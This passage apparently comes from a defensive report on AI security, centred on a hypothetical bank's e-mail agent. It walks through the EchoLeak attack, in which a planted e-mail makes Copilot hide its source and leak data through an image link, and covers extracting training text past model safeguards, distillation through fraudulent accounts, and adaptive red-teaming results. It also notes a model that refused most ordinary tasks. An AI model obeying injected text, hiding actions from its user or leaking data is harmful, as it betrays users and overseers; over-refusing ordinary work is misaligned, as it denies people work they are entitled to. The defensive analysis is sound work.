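Several earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation. Many of them used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising when an article was written. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *CheckMIABench*. On the Wikipedia data, a classifier that only counted words and had no access to the language model identified 94.7% of members at an FPR of 5%, far more than the best published attack. For a fairer test, Wang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on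 text in random order. They took models partway through training and compared text already used in training with text used later. None of six attacks did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat higher scores in *OLMo-Detect*, which matches members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 attacks on the open OLMo 2 models averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of the simplest, which adjusts the model's loss for how far a text can be compressed, scored 0.59 on text from the first stage of training and 0.78 on text from the second. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other material. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, scores changed by as much as 0.42.

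Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what each team tested. Attacks that need little computing power do little better than guessing on ordinary web text that a model was trained on about once, and somewhat better on certain curated data. LiRA does better than guessing on web text too, but few attackers have the computing power to use it on a large model. Testers should run a word-counting classifier on the same texts before reporting a success. These results offer little reassurance about Calderbrook's classifier, because developers usually fine-tune on the same examples several times.

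### Extracting text and copying models

A model that resists membership tests may still reproduce some of its training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial language models for *Extracting books from production language models*. In the best run on each model, they recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
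|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The team had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two models. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the team's other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The team mainly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and notified the four companies. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

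A famous book probably appears many times in the training data, whereas a customer's letter may appear once. Membership leaks and extraction don't reliably occur together, so an auditor should test for them separately. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were. They estimated that extracting even the easiest of those 713 with 90% probability would take about 230,000 attempts.

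Model extraction has become a commercial problem. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is a legitimate technique called distillation, but suppliers often forbid competitors to do it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could exceed. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes the company as saying that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a similar operation that aimed to extract the hidden reasoning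 of OpenAI's models without breaking into any system.

A supplier facing such networks has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimated that new methods had cut the data collected by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own early figure, and the company can't easily count queries its detectors miss.

### What protection costs

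| Measure | Cost | Membership inference | Data extraction | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Low, before training | Helps with repeated records | Helps with repeated text | No effect |
| Reduce overfitting | Little or none | Helps | Probably helps | No effect |
| Differentially private training | Lower accuracy, more computation | Limits it, by an amount that depends on ε | Limits it in the same way | No guarantee |
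| Limit queries | Inconvenience for heavy users | Little effect | Slows it | Slows it, unless the attacker has many accounts |
| Return labels without scores | None if users don't need scores | Makes it harder | Little use when the output is text | Makes it slower |

Query limits are a poor defence against membership inference because the attacker carries out most of the attack on shadow models and may need to query the target only once. Withholding confidence scores is a better defence, although some attacks need only the predicted labels. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that standard techniques against overfitting, or starting from a model already trained on other data, greatly reduced LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy.

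Calderbrook already fine-tunes a public model and withholds scores. It should also remove repeated photographs and stop training before the classifier becomes much more accurate on its training data than on new applications. It could then run LiRA on its own classifier, once with the scores an employee or a thief could get, and once with only the accept-or-reject answers applicants receive. Private training would be justified if the attack still identified members at an FPR of 0.1%, or if the bank planned to put the classifier in its phone app, where anyone could read the scores. These measures would not protect the records the e-mail agent opens while it works, because those records reach the model after training.

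## Limiting the damage from prompt injection

Each time Calderbrook's e-mail agent answers a customer, software assembles a prompt from the bank's instructions, the customer's message and any records the agent has opened. Anyone who writes to the bank therefore supplies part of that prompt, which is why the bank ranked indirect prompt injection first among attacks.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

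Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw in websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If a visitor enters SQL, the database's command language, instead of a surname, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a gap in it and the surname separately, so that the database never runs what goes in the gap.

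This works because a database, unlike a language model, handles commands and data differently. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter can add a sentence telling the model to treat every CV as data, but that sentence is just more text in the prompt, so it makes the attack less likely to work without ruling it out.

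David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there may never be a complete fix. He advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. With Calderbrook's agent as it stands, a stranger could then open any customer's record and send e-mail from the bank's address. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for a job if the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has taken precautions.

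### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mail and files. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a security research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending one e-mail. The team called the flaw EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources.

The attacker's e-mail sits in an employee's mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about some internal matter. Copilot searches the mailbox and files, finds the e-mail, and follows its instructions, which include not mentioning the e-mail. It writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes confidential data. The image loads automatically, without the employee clicking on anything, and loading it sends the data to the attacker.

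Microsoft had several controls in place, and the attack got past each of them.

| Design decision | How the attack got past it | What a defender could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions | The e-mail read like an ordinary request to a colleague | Plan for some hostile mail getting through |
| Copilot used outside mail and internal files in the same answer | The attacker's text and the confidential data met in one prompt | Use only internal sources unless the employee asks for outside mail |
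| A filter removed outside links from answers | It missed a less common way of writing a link | Permit a few safe formats and remove everything else |
| The screen loaded images automatically | Loading the image sent the data | Load no images from outside |
| The browser accepted content only from approved addresses | One approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other addresses | Approve no service that does this |

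Reddy and Gujral didn't reproduce the attack, so their judgements about which measure would have stopped which step are theoretical. They also contradict themselves on the second row. They write that the attack fails if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table they mark defaulting to internal sources as failing to stop the final theft. The text is more convincing, because an e-mail that never enters the prompt can't influence the answer.

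The second row is also the best place to intervene. The measures in the last three rows each block only one way out for the data, and an attacker may find another. Ravia (2025), presenting Aim Labs' findings in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and expects it to work on other assistants. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the general condition as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Calderbrook's agent has all three, because its job is to read strangers' mail, look up records and reply.

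Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw.

### Training the model and filtering its input

Developers can train a model to give the owner's instructions priority over any that appear in an e-mail or web page. They fine-tune it on examples of injected instructions and reward it for ignoring them. This places no burden on the user and appears to make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore them.

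A model can also have a low rate of obedience to injected instructions because it is too weak to carry them out or because it refuses many tasks of any kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 office tasks containing injections. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite carried out the attacker's goal in only 2.1% of cases, but it also completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted. Claude Fable 5 carried out the attacker's goal in 1.5% of cases, but it refused more than half of the ordinary tasks in the same environment.

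Filters are meant to stop hostile text before it reaches the model. Some look for suspicious phrases, some use another model to judge the message, and others mark outside text so the main model can recognise it. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Filters also have the same base-rate problem as backdoor scanners. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 to Calderbrook is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million messages would then divide as follows:

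| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about 1 in 106. A filter that caught every hostile message would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from harmless mail. To make half the alerts real, the bank would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless messages to about 1 in 10,500. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites the same argument about network monitoring, where a 1% false alarm rate can produce thousands of alerts a day.

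How much this matters depends on what the bank does with an alert. If Calderbrook receives 20,000 messages a day, the filter will flag about 202 of them. A security analyst who investigates each one as an attack will find about two real cases a day and may soon stop looking carefully. The bank could instead have clerks answer flagged messages by hand. At five minutes each, that would take about 17 hours a day, and a false alarm would only delay the reply.

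About one hostile message would still reach the agent every ten days. The number would probably be higher, because the filter's 95% block rate applies to attacks like those in its test. An attacker can also reword a blocked message and try again. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

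### Restricting tools and data

David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading an e-mail from a customer should be able to do only what that customer could do.

At Calderbrook, ordinary software would match the sender's address to a customer before the model sees the message, and would open only that customer's record. Because an attacker can forge a sender's address, the software would also send every reply to the address on file. If a thief posed as Ms Okafor and asked for her balance, the bank would send it only to Ms Okafor. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar limit for customer service chatbots.

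These limits have to be in software outside the model, because injected text could override an instruction in the prompt not to open other customers' records.

Restricting access doesn't protect customers from false replies. Suppose Ms Okafor forwards a suspicious invoice and asks whether it is real. Hidden text in the invoice could make the agent tell her, from the bank's genuine address, to pay it. She could lose her money even though no data leaked.

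### Separating the reader from the part that acts

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the request itself is hostile |
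| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Alter the details of an action, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get that document misjudged |
| Dual model | One model plans and has tools; another reads and has none; the planner uses the reader's results without seeing them | Falsify a result |
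| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which may call a reader without tools | Falsify a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen earlier |

The best-known example of the fifth design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For example, suppose a clerk at Calderbrook asks an assistant to send the details of Ms Okafor's valuation to a surveyor, whose address is in a recent e-mail. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

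1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and a list of tools. It never sees the surveyor's e-mail. It writes a short program:

```
message = read_email(sender="surveyor")
address = reader("Find the address to write to.", message)
details = open_record("Okafor", "valuation")
send_email(address, details)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and makes the tool calls.
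3. When the program needs something from the e-mail, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

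An injection in the surveyor's e-mail can make the reader return a thief's address, but it can't add a line to the program. The policy can then block the valuation from being sent, because the thief isn't allowed to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also uses an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL can block.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags can miss information revealed by which action a program takes. If a program sends one standard message when a customer is in debt and another when she isn't, the recipient learns whether she is in debt even though neither message contains tagged data.

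A more basic problem arises when the user asks the agent to obey a document. In a test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, so with policy checks off, the attacker could choose the actions. Four independently designed systems struggled with cases of this general kind, and *The LLMbda Calculus* suggests this may be a limit on all such defences.

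### What separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which a main agent gives work to several others. Using CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent included text it had read in an instruction to another, whose planner then treated the text as trusted. When the team made agents send such text through a separate channel that planners couldn't see, no attack succeeded.

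On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can fetch a second file if the first shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

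Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies on data, so their results mainly show the effect of fixing the program in advance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, attackers succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one category with policies switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack but made the system far less useful. The two sets of results probably differ because some attacks need an extra action, which a fixed program rules out, while others only change the data in an action the program already includes.

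*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. SecureClaw's designers had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison, so the results may understate what CaMeL can do. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable.

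CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A filter that cleans text before the agent reads it used about half the undefended agent's input tokens and 2.67 times its output tokens, with similar or better security. But that security result depends on the attacks in the test, whereas CaMeL restricts new actions however the attacker words the injection.

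### Approval and logging

A bank could require a clerk to approve everything the agent does. At 30 seconds per reply, approving 20,000 replies a day would take about 22 clerks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even an alert clerk can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

Approval works better for a few consequential actions, such as changing a customer's address. The clerk should see the exact change, the destination of any data and the message that prompted the request, all in plain text. The bank also has to identify every action that could do harm. In the EchoLeak attack, the data left when the employee's screen displayed Copilot's answer, without Copilot sending an e-mail, so a rule requiring approval for outgoing mail wouldn't have helped.

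Logging can reveal an attack in progress and provide evidence for incident response, though it doesn't prevent the attack. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers will probably need several attempts before an injection works. A list of the documents used for each answer would be useful in a case like EchoLeak, where the injected text included an instruction to conceal its source. These logs will contain customers' data, so the bank should protect them as carefully as it protects customer records.

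### The bank's redesigned agent

Calderbrook can't use CaMeL as it is, because CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. That is reasonable for the clerk in the surveyor example, who is an employee, but the e-mail agent takes requests from anyone who writes to the bank. If a planner turned each incoming message into a program, an attacker could control what the program does.

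The bank's programmers should therefore write the plans in advance. A model without tools reads the customer's message and chooses from a list of perhaps 20 request types, such as "balance" or "lost card". Ordinary software checks that the chosen type is on the list, opens the sender's record and runs the steps for that type. A second model can then write the reply from the request type and the relevant part of the record, without seeing the customer's message. The software removes images and links from the reply, then sends it to the address on file.

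An attacker can still make the first model choose the wrong type, so the bank has to make every item on the list safe to run by mistake. A thief may also have broken into a customer's mailbox, so full statements and identity documents should stay in the bank's app, where customers have to log in.

These limits take away some of what made the agent attractive.

| Task the agent can no longer do | What happens instead |
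|---|---|
| Answer an unusual question, or one about a forwarded document | A clerk replies |
| Follow instructions in an attachment | A clerk reads it and decides |
| Send records to a customer's accountant or a new e-mail address | The customer downloads them from the app |
| Change an address or make a payment | The customer logs in, and a clerk approves unusual cases |
| Search several customers' records, for example for an executor | A clerk does the search |
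| Use what a customer wrote in earlier messages | The customer explains again, or a clerk looks it up |

The last restriction also prevents an attacker from planting text in the agent's memory for later use. Calderbrook would keep automatic replies to routine questions, which may be most of its mail. Before rebuilding anything, it can check this by having clerks sort a few thousand past messages into the proposed types. If half the messages fit none of them, the agent may not save enough work to justify its cost.

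The logs also become more useful, because the new software should never try to open a second customer's record while answering a message. Any such attempt points to a programming error or an intruder, so an alert for it is much more reliable than one from a filter that is right once in 106 alerts.

### Whether the flaw is permanent

David C thinks prompt injection may always be with us because it follows from how language models process text. He also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection. Programmers built databases into many websites before most had dealt with the flaw, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became common only after years of breaches. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They point out that adversarial examples in image recognition remain unsolved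 after more than a decade of research.

Tests of newer models are more encouraging. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against the undefended GPT-4.1 and in none against the newer GPT-5.5. The team warns against treating this as immunity because the attacks were a fixed set. In a large public competition, attackers who could adapt their methods found weaknesses in every leading model tested.

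Both views can be right, because attacks can succeed less often even without a boundary between instructions and data. Even with no successful attacks in 949 cases, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. If Calderbrook received two hostile messages a day, that rate would mean up to about three successful attacks a year, and possibly more if attackers improved their methods.

Whether three successful attacks a year are tolerable depends on what each one can reach. The original agent had access to every customer's record, so a single successful attack could expose them all, and a better model wouldn't justify restoring that access. But a better model could justify letting the agent answer a wider range of general questions about the bank's products, provided it couldn't access customer records while doing so. The worst result would then be a misleading reply to one customer, which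 the bank could correct.

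## Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

GPT-5.5 withstood every injection in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, but the set of attacks was fixed. A real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the attack until something works. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks, and a test without them can give badly wrong results.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to indirect prompt injection. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model, and the best succeeded in 81%. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the increase didn't come from tailoring attacks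 to individual tasks. The attacks also worked in three other settings, including travel and banking.

### A test procedure

Suppose Calderbrook has rebuilt its e-mail agent around the fixed list of request types. The bank hires testers to attack the new agent before it deals with customers.

The testers begin by writing down the threat model and what counts as a successful attack. Their attacker has an ordinary account, can send any number of e-mails and knows how the agent works, but has no access to the bank's servers. Success should be an event anyone can check, such as the software opening a second customer's record, a reply going to an address that isn't on file, or the first model choosing a request type that doesn't match the customer's request.

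Next they run known attacks, which is cheap. If the agent fails, the bank can fix it before paying for harder tests. Passing is only weak evidence that the agent is secure.

The testers then design attacks for this agent, using the list of request types and the wording of the bank's instructions. They should assume that an attacker has this information too, because an employee might leak it. Like CAISI, they should set aside some customer messages for the final measurement.

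Testers should fix the attacker's budget in advance so that nobody can stop the test early when the results look good. The budget covers the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work, the computing power and the feedback that the attacker gets.

Someone then has to check the scoring by hand. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used a program to score 945 simulated attacks on language models, and the program counted 108 successes. A broader rule, which searched each whole answer for protected information, counted 152. In one scenario, where an assistant had to keep a supplier assessment confidential, the count rose from 0 to 24 out of 45. Some of the extra cases revealed nothing new because the answers only repeated what the attacker had already written, and a person reading them can tell these apart from real leaks.

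The report should include failed attacks, the results for each scenario and the uncertainty in every rate. It should also give the agent's performance on ordinary work, because a defence can reduce it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes one attack on an agent protected by PromptGuard, a filter that throws out suspicious documents. The filter blocked most of the injections but also threw out data the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks.

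### Twelve defences

The researchers who broke most of the early defences for image classifiers had to design an attack for each one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for 12 language model defences. Some of these are meant to stop prompt injection, and others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

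The team used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, although this is unreliable with text because a word can't change by a small amount. The second was a language model that the team trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. The third was a search program that kept the most promising attacks and used a language model to generate variations. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest held by the team. The table gives the best result from the automated attacks.

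| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording marks the trusted text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
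| Secret knowledge | A hidden check, unknown to the attacker, reveals that a model has changed its task | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, every case tested |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Their success rate was as little as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario. The team checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

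These percentages show that the defences can fail, but they don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and didn't try to find the minimum needed. They also gave the search program the filters' confidence scores, which a bank could withhold. Secrecy may not help much, though, because the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time even without information about its hidden check.

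Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences restricts an agent's tools and data as Calderbrook's redesign does, so the results are not evidence against that approach.

### What the attacker learns in 15 rounds

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from further attempts. In each of their 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another that is doing a job such as drafting replies to support tickets. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's answer and feedback from the scoring program, then tries again, up to 15 times. The defender starts afresh each time. Three models played both roles, and the table shows how often each one failed as a defender.

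| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, when the team stopped to limit the amount of computing.

Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that couldn't see them succeeded in none, although they also had 15 attempts.

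The averages do not show that Opus 4.6 and Gemini have opposite weaknesses. In a repeat test, Opus 4.6 gave away a secret from another user's session in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. When the attacker forged new review scores for a rejected conference paper, Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

The team then added a paragraph telling the models to distrust late additions that contradict the main text. In two scenarios involving forged authority, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none. The paragraph made no difference to leaks of the session secret, which stayed at 18 of 45. A company choosing a model should therefore look for scenarios like its own instead of relying on an average.

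The defenders in these scenarios only wrote answers and had no working tools, so the rates may not carry over to a deployed agent. The pattern of learning probably applies to Calderbrook, because its agent also treats each e-mail as new. A fraudster with an account could practise on the agent and read every reply. He would learn much less from e-mails sent in Ms Okafor's name, because the replies would go to her. The bank could use ordinary software to count unusual requests from each sender, which would reveal repeated attempts.

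### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts on the bank's agent and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts.

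A rate of 1% isn't low if the attacker can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1% and k at 100, this is 63%. So even after the testers' 300 failures, someone who sends 100 hostile e-mails could still be more likely than not to succeed. If Calderbrook receives two hostile messages a day and wants to expect fewer than one success a year, p has to be below 1 in 730. Showing that would take about 2,200 attempts without a success.

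Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often unrealistic because many may be versions of the same idea. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which two automated tools produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on one small model. The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately and then tried new attacks. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other version on 11. The researchers think this was partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. If Calderbrook's 300 attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all the versions of an idea failed together, the test would amount to ten attempts, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 1%.

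Some scenarios are also harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios would explain the difference. For example, if attacks never worked in half of the scenarios and worked 10% of the time in the rest, the three rates would be 5%, 33% and 50%. CAISI found something similar when it tried five kinds of hijacking 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have raised it to nearly 100%.

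An attacker who learns has the opposite effect, because p rises with each attempt. Across all three defenders in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in the first round 3 times in 945. At that rate, the formula gives a 4.7% chance of success after 15 rounds, but the actual figure was 11.4%. No standard correction exists, since nobody knows in advance how fast an attacker will learn. Testers can report how success grew with effort, as Jain and colleagues did, and should state that any upper bound applies only to attackers like the ones in the test.

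### Prompt injection in 2026 models

Published attack success rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The table gives the rate within 15 attempts on tests developed with or by Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the first six figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5. The other four come from Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

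| Model | Developer | Who published the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
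| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Gray Swan | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

The two publishers may not have used the same attacks, so the difference between 2.0% and 2.3% is not meaningful, but a gap as large as 2% to 94% should still matter to anyone choosing a model. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also develops tests with Nvidia and runs contests that AI companies sponsor.

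The low rates probably overstate the security of the best models. According to TechFeed, the benchmark behind Anthropic's figures uses 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had near-perfect scores. Existing attacks are a weaker test than attacks written for the model under test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat robust models often work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks collected from older models may therefore miss the weaknesses of a newer, stronger one.

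Results for Opus 4.8 are consistent with this. On Anthropic's benchmark, a single attack attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that when an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan targeted the same model in a coding environment, a single attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The two tests also used different tasks, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap.

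*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's test with strong attacks. Its rate in the contest is lower partly because the contest counts every attempt, including clumsy ones, and because in most scenarios an attempt succeeded only if the agent also hid the attack from its user.

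Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, since contestants could read the whole conversation before attacking. This claim seems too strong, because a few skilled contestants strongly influenced the results, and others just as skilled may not have entered. New rounds help with this problem, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

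Some developers' figures are harder to compare. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own result for GPT-6 Sol, which amounts to a failure rate of 2.87%. If each attempt independently has a 2.87% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 35% of the time. If the defence always fails on the same few cases and never on the others, the rate would stay at 2.87% however often an attacker tried. A buyer should ask OpenAI which is closer to the truth before comparing the model with those in the table.

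The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the agent's work, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of cases (the 95% upper confidence bound).

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

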